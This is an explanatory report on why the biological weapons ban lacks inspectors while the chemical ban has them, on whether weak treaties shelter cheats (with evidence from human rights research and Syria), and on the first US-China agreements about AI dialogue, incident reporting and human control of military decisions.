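| Known cheating in the meantime | Iraq's weapons programme, from about 1981 to 1991, and North Korea's undeclared plutonium, which inspectors detected in 1992 |

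## Why is the biological weapons ban still unverified when the chemical ban has inspectors?

The IAEA had inspectors whose powers governments could extend, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons, has never had inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors who may, on paper, go anywhere in a member state. Diplomats mostly treated biological and chemical weapons as one subject until 1969, then accepted a weak agreement on biological weapons and held out for a strong one on chemical weapons. These treaties come closer to a controlled comparison than any other pair of arms treaties, but the comparison is imperfect because governments chose which weapon to ban first, and they chose the one they cared about less.

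### Splitting the two weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let governments keep making and storing them. In July 1969 Britain proposed banning biological weapons first, in a separate treaty. Armies had fought with poison gas in the First World War and still held large stocks of it, so few governments would give it up without strong checks on their rivals. Biological weapons seemed easier to renounce, since they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. President Nixon gave them up in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty, but kept the American chemical stockpile.

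The Soviet Union at first objected that a separate treaty on biological weapons would make chemical weapons look acceptable, but it dropped the objection in March 1971. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the two superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and negotiators in Geneva finished on 28 September, less than eight weeks later.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Britain's 1969 draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports of their use, but the superpowers left this out. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* lists headlines reporting that Britain refused to sponsor the 1971 draft and then sought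 changes to it.

In March 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a chemical weapons ban on the same pattern, also without international inspectors. By April, according to the same headlines, the United States and Britain were resisting it. Western governments could therefore have accepted a weak chemical ban at once, but they decided to wait in the hope of a strong one.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the biological treaty's official records, was about to expand its own biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation whose cover was making drugs and vaccines for civilians. Estimates of the whole programme's peak workforce run to about 60,000 people, at dozens of sites. The programme was much larger than the one the United States had given up.

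In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, a speech on New Paradigms Forum, the website of former American arms control official Christopher Ford, puts the death toll above 100. In March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

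Western experts could not settle the matter from outside, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military site in the city, but they could not examine patients, hospital records or the site. Soviet doctors brought their account to the United States in 1988, and some American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the US government to give up biological weapons.

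The evidence came out only as the Soviet Union was collapsing. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and concluded that the work was for weapons, although their hosts denied it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city, where two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes. The team mapped where the victims had been on one day in April. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military site, and animals had died in villages further along the same line.

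The Sverdlovsk dispute lasted thirteen years, compared with six for the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which stood in plain view. The two sides disagreed about what had happened at Sverdlovsk, and the treaty provided no way to find out.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological sites. They started with civilian sites but never agreed on terms for visiting military ones, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s. Ford complains in his speech that Russia has never properly declared its biological weapons programme over, and that Vladimir Putin's government went back to denying that it had existed.

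### What waiting for the chemical ban produced

The biological treaty committed its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, which they did for two decades. In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections that a host could not refuse. The Soviet Union rejected the idea, then accepted it in August 1987, during the same policy change that brought inspectors to its missile sites. American officials again grew more cautious when they faced possible inspections at home, and in 1991 the United States proposed giving hosts more control over what inspectors could see. Negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, and 130 states signed it in January 1993.

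Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects the declared sites. Its inspectors watched members destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

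Any member can also demand a challenge inspection in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. The host can cover sensitive equipment and keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of keeping a secret chemical weapons programme. It asked the OPCW to confirm which poison had been used, but not to inspect a site in Russia. A government that asks for a challenge inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused country can also keep inspectors out for four and a half days, which may be enough time to empty a laboratory.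 The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but as with the IAEA's special inspections, members are least willing to use the strongest power in the treaty. Nearly all the verification has come from routine inspections, which don't require anyone to make an accusation.

Waiting for these inspectors left countries free to own chemical weapons for longer. Iraq used them against Iran from 1983 to 1988, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of people with them in the Kurdish town of Halabja. But Iraq was already violating the Geneva Protocol's ban on using the weapons, so it might well have broken an uninspected ban on owning them too. The effect on the superpowers is clearer. The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 but started again in 1987, and it and Russia eventually declared nearly 70,000 tonnes between them.

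A weak chemical weapons ban in 1972 would probably have kept the United States from resuming production. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban, which suggests that it would have cheated on a chemical one too. Waiting seems to have been the better choice for chemical weapons, although Western governments could not have known in 1972 that a leader like Gorbachev would come to power.

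### Attempts to strengthen the biological ban

In 1986, while the dispute over Sverdlovsk continued, the biological treaty's members agreed to exchange information every year about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes in 1991. Nobody checks these reports, and members face no penalty for not sending them. Until the 2020s, fewer than half of the members reported in a typical year. Russia did use its 1992 report to acknowledge the Soviet programme, though the United States considered its answer incomplete.

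In 1991, members also set up VEREX, a group of government experts, to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. Like the seismologists' Group of Scientific Experts, it left the political judgement to governments. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite images to inspectors stationed permanently at a site. The experts agreed that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful, because a false declaration is harder to keep up when somebody can visit the building and interview the staff.

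VEREX influenced governments quite quickly. In September 1994, a special conference gave a new body, the Ad Hoc Group, a mandate to negotiate ways of strengthening the treaty (Dando and Whitby, 2025, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). The Group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001, and its chairman's draft protocol ran to about 200 pages. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant sites, received occasional visits to them, and let a new organisation investigate suspected violations.

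On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no amount of redrafting would fix it. The Bush administration argued that the visits would be unlikely to catch a cheat, that they would endanger military and commercial secrets, and that the protocol could undermine export controls on sensitive equipment. The first two objections can both be true, because a short visit to a vaccine factory could miss a weapons programme and still show a competitor how the factory makes its vaccine. The transparency-security trade-off may have been too severe for the United States to accept inspections.

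Some of the secrets were military. In September 2001 The New York Times reported on classified American research on defending against biological weapons. In one project the Pentagon built a small plant from commercially available equipment to learn whether a hostile state could do so unnoticed. The United States considered this work legal, but inspectors might not have agreed.

The other members could have carried on without the United States, and some wanted to. But Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, writes in *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (CBW Events, 2025) that the consensus rule halted the Group's work. In December 2001 the Americans tried to end the Group's mandate, and the review conference had to adjourn for a year.

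For the next two decades, members mostly held discussions. In 2006 they created a three-person support unit, far too small to do what the IAEA's staff did after Iraq. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the 2022 review conference that verification had been deadlocked for 20 years, according to Global Issues' *‘Critical opportunity’ to protect against biological warfare, countries hear* (2022).

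### The working group created in 2022

That conference set up a working group with a mandate to develop measures, "including possible legally binding measures" (quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos 2024, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*). Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics. The group works by consensus, and it missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. When its session ended that December, members had agreed on only about half of the draft report.

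The working group's members moved faster in 2026. By the end of August, they had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of their report's text, including most of the material on verification (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). But agreement on each passage depended on their later accepting the whole report, so any member could still withdraw its consent. They had five working days left, in a final session scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*).

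Even complete success in December would not bring inspectors. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a clear consensus that the review conference due in 2027 should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. Members would also set up one body to advise on science and another to help poorer countries use biology peacefully. They still disagree about which parts of the treaty to verify. The United States wants the new group to focus on the promises not to make or keep weapons. Others want it to cover the whole treaty, including the promise to share biological technology, which would let them challenge countries that refuse to export equipment.

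Russia and Iran objected in several sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and in August the United States questioned references to legally binding measures. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" if members failed to agree in December. Some delegates were already talking about moving the work to another forum. Twenty-five years after the protocol failed, members could hope at most for a new mandate to discuss verification.

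### The American proposal to use AI

In September 2025 the United States briefly appeared to have changed its position. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the announcement a meaningful opportunity. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also welcomed it and was planning its own pilot project to look for signs of dangerous research.

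Little followed, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* recounts. The White House published no plan, and the American delegation held a lunchtime event at the group's session that December instead of submitting a working paper. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested there that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The officials on the panel avoided a question about how to make such a system reliable.

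Software could help analysts compare declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, but it would still need information that governments are free to withhold. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI can improve how members collect and interpret information but cannot create a verification system that they have not agreed to. A government accused on the basis of an algorithm's output would also want to know how the algorithm had reached its conclusion, and the treaty would give inspectors no right to check the accusation on site.

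### Lock-in, biology or industry?

The 1972 treaty may have held back stronger monitoring. Once biological weapons were illegal, negotiators focused on chemical weapons, and they were still finishing that treaty when the political opening of 1987 to 1992 came. Talks on a biological protocol began only in 1995, and because members customarily decided by consensus, one government was able to stop the talks. The chemical treaty lets its members decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. In June 2018 they used such a vote to task the OPCW with identifying who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The measure passed by 82 votes to 24, despite Russia's opposition.

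The 1972 biological weapons treaty probably delayed serious negotiations over inspections by some years, but there is much less reason to think it caused their failure. Those negotiations required consensus, but so did the chemical treaty negotiations, which succeeded. The West had a weak bargaining position on germ weapons because Nixon had given up the American arsenal more than two years before the 1972 treaty was signed, whereas the United States still had chemical weapons to trade. Israel, which has never joined the biological treaty, has shown no more interest in biological inspections than the treaty's members have. In 2001 the Bush administration argued that the proposed visits would not work and would give away secrets, not that the 1972 text was good enough.

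Biology is also harder to check. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, and inspectors can list the main ingredients and follow them from factory to factory. Living organisms multiply, so a state can keep a tiny sample and grow a stock when it wants one. Tracking quantities of material, as the IAEA does with uranium, therefore doesn't work. The equipment also has peaceful uses. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries. Both treaties allow states to hold relevant items only for peaceful purposes, and an inspector can infer the purpose of a warehouse of nerve gas more easily than that of a fermentation tank.

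Suppose, as an invented example, that one of 2,000 declared sites is secretly making weapons, and that a visit has an 80 per cent chance of raising the alarm there. If visits also raise false alarms at 3 per cent of innocent sites, inspectors can expect about 60 false alarms, and any given alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If the false alarm rate were 0.1 per cent, they could expect about two false alarms, and the chance would be 29 per cent. Governments will not confront a rival over an alarm that has a 1 per cent chance of being real, and they have reason to fear false alarms at their own sites.

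Still, inspectors with enough access have found biological weapons programmes. The experts who visited Biopreparat in 1991 understood what they were seeing. In Iraq after the Gulf War, UN inspectors noticed that the government had imported far more of some laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons material. The next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted that it had loaded the material into weapons. The inspectors in Iraq could go almost anywhere in a defeated country for years, which was much more access than the 2001 draft offered.

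Industry also influenced the two treaties in opposite ways. American chemical companies helped negotiators design the inspections, let governments practise them in working plants, and lobbied the Senate to ratify the chemical treaty in 1997. They wanted to distance themselves from poison gas and protect their exports. The treaty restricts trade with non-members, and the companies' trade association estimated that staying out could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in exports.

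American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. A drug company's most valuable secret may be the organism it grows, which a visitor could in principle carry away in a single sample. Russian officials had also visited Pfizer sites in 1994 under the agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and the experience did not make the industry more willing to accept visits. Drug companies also stood to gain nothing from the protocol comparable to the chemical firms' exports.

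Industry's opposition stemmed partly from the biology and probably did not decide the outcome. The Bush administration had military secrets to protect and was sceptical of arms control generally, so it might well have rejected the protocol even if drug companies had supported it. The companies probably mattered more in the 1990s, when their opposition made the Clinton administration reluctant to push for stronger visits and left the draft weaker and easier to dismiss. The difficulty of telling weapons work from innocent work seems the best single explanation, because it made inspections less likely to catch a cheat and more burdensome for honest hosts.

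The five facts for the two bans are these:

| Fact | Biological weapons ban | Chemical weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| What monitors could see at first | Nothing beyond what intelligence agencies could learn for themselves | From 1997, declared weapons and factories, with a right to demand inspection of any other site |
| What changed | Annual reports from 1986, which many members do not send; no inspectors | Little in what inspectors may see; since 2018 the OPCW can also identify who carried out attacks in Syria |
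| Years the change took | 14 to the annual reports; more than 54 without inspectors | 21 from the 1972 Soviet proposal to a treaty with inspectors, 25 until it took effect |
| What triggered it | Distrust after Sverdlovsk for the reports; the Soviet collapse and the discoveries in Iraq for the failed protocol | Gorbachev's change of policy for the inspections; attacks in Syria for the 2018 decision |
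| Known cheating in the meantime | The Soviet programme until 1992, and smaller ones elsewhere | None before 1997, when there was no ban on possession to break, though Iraq broke the 1925 ban on use |

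## Do weak agreements shelter cheats and give violators standing?

The Soviet Union made germ weapons for more than fifteen years while belonging to a treaty that banned them. Critics of weak agreements use cases like this to argue that such agreements shelter a government that cheats, because others believe it is complying. They also argue that signing gives a violator standing, so other governments treat it as respectable, let it vote on the rules and press it less to change. Sheltered cheating has to stay secret, but a government may keep its standing even after everyone knows about its violations.

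### What sheltering requires

An agreement shelters a cheat only if the cheating goes undetected, the honest parties become less vigilant because of the agreement, and the cheat gains more than it would have with no agreement. A violation that nobody detected for years meets only the first condition.

A cheat may gain less than critics assume, because hiding a weapon takes resources and risks exposure. The gain also depends heavily on whether the honest parties relax. As an invented example, suppose a weapon is worth 10 to a state whose rivals are prepared for it, and 16 if they are not. Under a ban, the state must spend 3 on hiding the weapon and has a 20 per cent chance of being exposed and losing 10. If its rivals are unprepared, cheating is worth 16 − 3 − 2 = 11, slightly more than the 10 it could get from an open programme without a ban. But if they stay half prepared, so that the weapon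 is worth only 13, cheating is worth 8 and the state would have been better off with no agreement.

### The Soviet and Iraqi programmes

Soviet cheating did go mostly unseen until defectors exposed it, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out.

It is harder to show that the treaty made the Soviet Union's rivals lower their guard. Britain had abandoned its germ weapons in the 1950s, and President Nixon gave up the American ones in 1969, before there was a treaty. The treaty may have kept the United States from reversing that decision. The United States never resumed making germ weapons, even after it began to suspect the Soviet Union of cheating, but in 1987 it resumed making chemical weapons, which no treaty yet banned it from owning. However, American officials had also concluded in 1969 that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal,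 so the United States might not have resumed making them even without the treaty. It did spend more on vaccines and other defences in the 1980s, without knowing how large the Soviet programme was.

The Soviet programme would probably have existed without the treaty. It had begun decades earlier and expanded in the 1970s largely because leading biologists persuaded the government that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. If his account is accurate, they did not think they were exploiting a rival that had disarmed. The treaty also gave the United States grounds for complaint after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, because without the treaty a Soviet anthrax factory would have been legal.

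Inspectors also missed Iraq's nuclear programme, and their visits helped the country look innocent. In August 1990 the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, Jon Jennekens, reportedly called Iraq's cooperation exemplary. Iraq's enemies had been less trusting a decade earlier. Iran bombed the reactor site at Tuwaitha in September 1980, and Israel destroyed the larger reactor nine months later.

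Countries with less to fear from Iraq were more relaxed. Western companies sold Iraq machine tools and other equipment that it used in its nuclear programme. Iraq's clean safeguards record made these sales easier to defend, but many Western governments also wanted to keep Iraq from losing its war with Iran and might have allowed the sales anyway.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave Iraq some shelter, mainly from its suppliers' suspicions. Membership made it easier to buy research reactors and the highly enriched fuel that Iraq later planned to seize for a bomb. But the treaty is unlikely to be the reason Iraq wanted a bomb. Saddam Hussein wanted one because of Iran and Israel, and the Israeli attack seems to have pushed him into a larger and more secret effort. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty. Iraq would probably have tried to do the same outside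 the treaty, with more trouble buying reactors and less need to hide.

### Do governments get credit for signing?

The argument about standing holds only if governments earn credit for signing rather than complying, this credit is worth having, and they would face more pressure to change without it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on human rights treaties. Most countries have signed several of these treaties, and the committees that monitor compliance cannot punish violators.

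Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, studied genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not, but this could be because democratic or richer countries both ratify more and behave better. She therefore used a statistical model to test whether the number of years since ratification made any difference to a country's record after accounting for its wealth, level of democracy, population, wars, record in the previous year and other factors.

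Eight of her ten tests on United Nations treaties found no statistically significant difference. The other two found that countries that had ratified the genocide and torture conventions had worse records than the model predicted. The genocide result appears only when the model allows for fixed differences between countries, and the torture result appears only when it does not. This is weak evidence that ratifying makes a government behave worse. The lack of any reliable improvement is better supported.

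Full democracies did better on some measures, though the effect could be very small. Men's share of seats in their parliaments was about 0.04 of a percentage point lower than expected for each year since they had ratified the convention on women's political rights. But full democracies that had ratified did worse than expected on torture.

Hathaway's explanation is close to the argument about standing. A treaty creates obligations, but it also lets a government announce what it stands for. If nobody checks whether the government complies, the announcement may satisfy critics without a harder change of policy. She contrasts this with an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments abroad, where information about compliance is easy to get. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted the rule became less likely to impose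 restrictions. If Hathaway is right, the problem is weak monitoring more than treaties themselves.

However, she is cautious about concluding that ratification makes abuses worse. Governments with worse records may be more eager to ratify, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

### The paradox of empty promises

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) make a stronger argument, that ratification can shield a government from criticism by making it look legitimate. But they also think the same treaties help activists, who can hold a government to what it has signed. They call this combination the "paradox of empty promises".

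They studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999, scoring each on a five-point scale of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Most of the scores came from the US State Department's annual human rights reports. They compared each state's score with how many of six main UN treaties it had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to. The table gives their estimates of the chance that an otherwise average state practises "widespread" repression, the middle level of the scale.

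| Type of state | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with no links to international NGOs | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy with strong links | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy with no links to international NGOs | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy with strong links | 14% | 26% |

Going from no treaties to six raises the chance by 12 to 14 percentage points, while strong links to NGOs lower it by 7 to 9. An autocracy with all six treaties and strong NGO links therefore does worse than one with neither.

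The estimate for treaties is fragile. Recorded repression and the number of ratifications both rose over the period, so one could appear to cause the other even if it didn't. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for differences between years, in a model that also left out each state's past record, the estimated effect of each treaty fell by half and was no longer statistically significant.

The finding on NGOs held up better, but it does not show that the treaties helped the activists. The model estimates the effects of treaties and NGO links separately, and does not test whether the links help more in countries that have ratified the treaties. A government that lets its citizens join foreign organisations may also be less repressive for other reasons.

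Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) explains more fully how activists could use a treaty. Ratification puts an issue on the national agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court, and encourages people to organise because they have a better chance of winning. She expected this to matter most in countries that are partly democratic or becoming democratic, because people in stable democracies need the treaty less and people in harsh dictatorships have little chance to use it. Her statistical results broadly fit this pattern, including for torture and fair trials, after she tried to correct for governments choosing which treaties to ratify. An average over all countries can hide an effect that is concentrated in some of them.

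### Did behaviour get worse, or did monitors see more?

The most serious challenge to the pessimistic results is that the scores behind them may not be comparable over time. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that Amnesty International and the State Department changed how they find and interpret evidence of abuse. Suppose torture cases in a country fall from 100 a year to 80, while monitors go from finding 30 per cent of them to finding 60 per cent. Recorded cases rise from 30 to 48, even though there was less torture.

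Fariss built a measure that allows the standard behind the annual reports to change over time. He anchored it with records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers compile and correct long afterwards. Using this measure, Fariss (2017) found in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* that countries that ratify human rights treaties respect those rights more, the opposite of the earlier result.

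Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had considered a version of this problem. They compared how much the State Department wrote about torture in a country three years before and three years after it ratified the Convention against Torture, and saw no systematic increase. But in their own figures, 11 of the 14 ratifying countries had longer entries afterwards, and the average length more than doubled, from about 256 words to 551. The reports may have been getting longer for every country, so this does not show that ratification attracted the attention, though it fits Fariss's claim that monitors were recording more over time.

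Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, looked for the source of the bias by analysing the reports' text with software and running an experiment on the people who turn reports into scores. They found that the scorers' judgement had not drifted, but that there was bias in how monitors gather and report information.

This supports part of Fariss's case but does not prove that governments behave better. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) objected that his measure depends too heavily on mass killings, which are rare. When they replaced the data on torture, imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers, the measure still showed the same improvement. Overall, the research gives little reason to believe that ratifying a weak treaty usually makes a government more repressive. It also leaves open whether ratification does much good in countries where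 people cannot organise.

### Syria after 2013

Syria is a hard case for both sides because joining an agreement led to extensive disarmament, but the government still cheated. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under American and Russian pressure and to avoid airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed that all of them had been destroyed.

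The convention gives inspectors strong powers on paper, but during the civil war they depended on the Syrian government for access and safety. From 2014 onwards, the organisation's experts found gaps in Syria's declaration. Yet in July 2014 the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said on television that all of Syria's chemical weapons were out of the country. Syrian forces were already dropping chlorine, an industrial chemical that is legal to own but not to use as a weapon. In April 2017 they killed dozens of people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

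It took a long time to hold Syria responsible. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for the Khan Shaykhun chemical attack in a report in October 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate the next month. OPCW members then voted in June 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In April 2020, its team found the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. A year later, members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, seven and a half years after it joined the OPCW.

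But a vote in an organisation with more than 190 members is not worth much, and membership did not protect Syria from attack. The United States struck a Syrian airbase after Khan Shaykhun, and in 2018 it bombed chemical weapons sites together with Britain and France. Russia's vetoes protected Bashar al-Assad's government far more than Syria's seat at the OPCW did, and Russia would have been Syria's ally even if Syria had not joined. The clearest benefit of signing was that it helped Assad avoid airstrikes in 2013. In return he had to give up apparently most of a large arsenal and accept continuing scrutiny. A September 2013 decision requires the OPCW to report on Syria every month, and the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) shows that it was still doing so in May 2026.

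How much Assad kept is only now becoming clear. His government fell in December 2024, and its successor has let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that the OPCW has received information about more than 100 others. By January 2026 OPCW teams had visited 19 sites, only four of them declared, and collected more than 6,000 documents, according to Global Issues. In May the OPCW reported finding dozens of undeclared chemical weapons.

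Syria therefore did shelter some of its programme behind a false declaration. Without the agreement, it would probably have kept the 1,300 tonnes too, and Islamic State or other armed groups might have captured some of them during the years of war. American threats brought Syria into the convention and a change of government opened the undeclared sites, but both times the convention supplied inspectors who could do the work. On balance, having Syria in the convention seems to have been much better than leaving it out.

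### How far the human rights findings carry over

Governments have stronger reasons to police each other's weapons than each other's treatment of prisoners. A government that tortures its own citizens does not directly harm other states, and, as Hathaway observes, other states gain nothing by retaliating in kind. A secret missile threatens at least one other state, which will usually have spies, satellites and weapons of its own. Signing a treaty is therefore less likely to satisfy a military rival than a distant government with no great interest in Syrian or Guatemalan prisoners. Iran and Israel both attacked Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor even though Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

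Responding in kind has limits, however. A state must first detect the violation, which weak monitoring makes difficult, and it must have something suitable to withhold. Wasil and colleagues note that after Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. This penalized Russia but left both sides with less monitoring than before.

Standing can also be worth more under a security agreement. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui stress that human rights treaties offer no material reward for good behaviour. But members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can buy reactors and fuel more easily, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoid restrictions on trade in certain chemicals. A violator can therefore gain more by staying in such an agreement, and the other members can take more away if they can agree to do so.

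Pressure from activists probably carries over least well. Victims of torture know what happened to them, and their families can tell Amnesty International, but very few people know what is inside a secret weapons laboratory, and those who do may have to flee the country before they can talk, as Vladimir Pasechnik did. Still, in 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in Iran. Wasil and colleagues describe how the IAEA then inspected, found that Iran had broken its obligations, and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The revelation led to a legal case against Iran because Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan had broken no promise under that treaty, so no such case could have been made against them.

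Fariss's warning about measurement applies to weapons at least as much as to human rights. The IAEA caught North Korea in a false declaration in 1992, within months of starting inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Counting known violations would therefore make an agreement with good inspectors look worse than one with none.

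## What first AI agreements exist, and how do their advocates expect them to grow?

As of early December 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. According to an American minister, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had no agreement that let either government check the other's compliance. Some researchers and commentators still see these steps as a route to proper verification, though they disagree about what should come first.

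### The dialogue and the incident channel

China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI during President Trump's visit to China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their teams held a first exchange in September, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as part of wider trade consultations. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the talks. The dialogue is therefore run by economic officials, who have many other things to negotiate and no particular reason to press for verification.

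After the summit, each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term, and claims that both sides agreed to use that name, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

Neither quoted passage defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wanted to know who would be at each end of the channel.

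The channel does not seem to have been working by 10 November, more than six weeks after the announcement. In a speech that day, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Each side could learn something about the other's methods from this exchange, but each government would choose what to share.

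Both governments had promised another exchange in November, and United Daily News gave the date as the 27th. On 24 November, a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin proposed discussing next what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. As of early December, the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet again, had not yet taken place. It is scheduled for 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

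### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government mentioned this in any written statement it released after the talks.

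The Chinese account is vaguer. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* summarizes this sentence similarly, and neither version mentions the military. China also reported a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI when the United States had not yet published its own account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

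| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the dialogue | The "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November | The "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November |
| September: the channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: human control | Humans always involved in military decisions; no AI autonomy in major military actions (Bessent, in an interview) | AI should remain under human control (Xi, in the official summary) |

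Bessent also gave two versions of the promise. One requires human involvement in any military decision, and the other requires it only for launching a "major military operation." An AI system that chose a single target by itself would break the first but probably not the second.

Even a precise promise would be very hard to check. Satellite images may show a drone, but not whether an officer approved the strike. Inspectors would need records from the weapons' control systems, which both countries would be especially reluctant to share with each other. China-US Focus noted, in discussing an earlier round of AI talks, that matching statements by the two governments would be difficult to verify or enforce.

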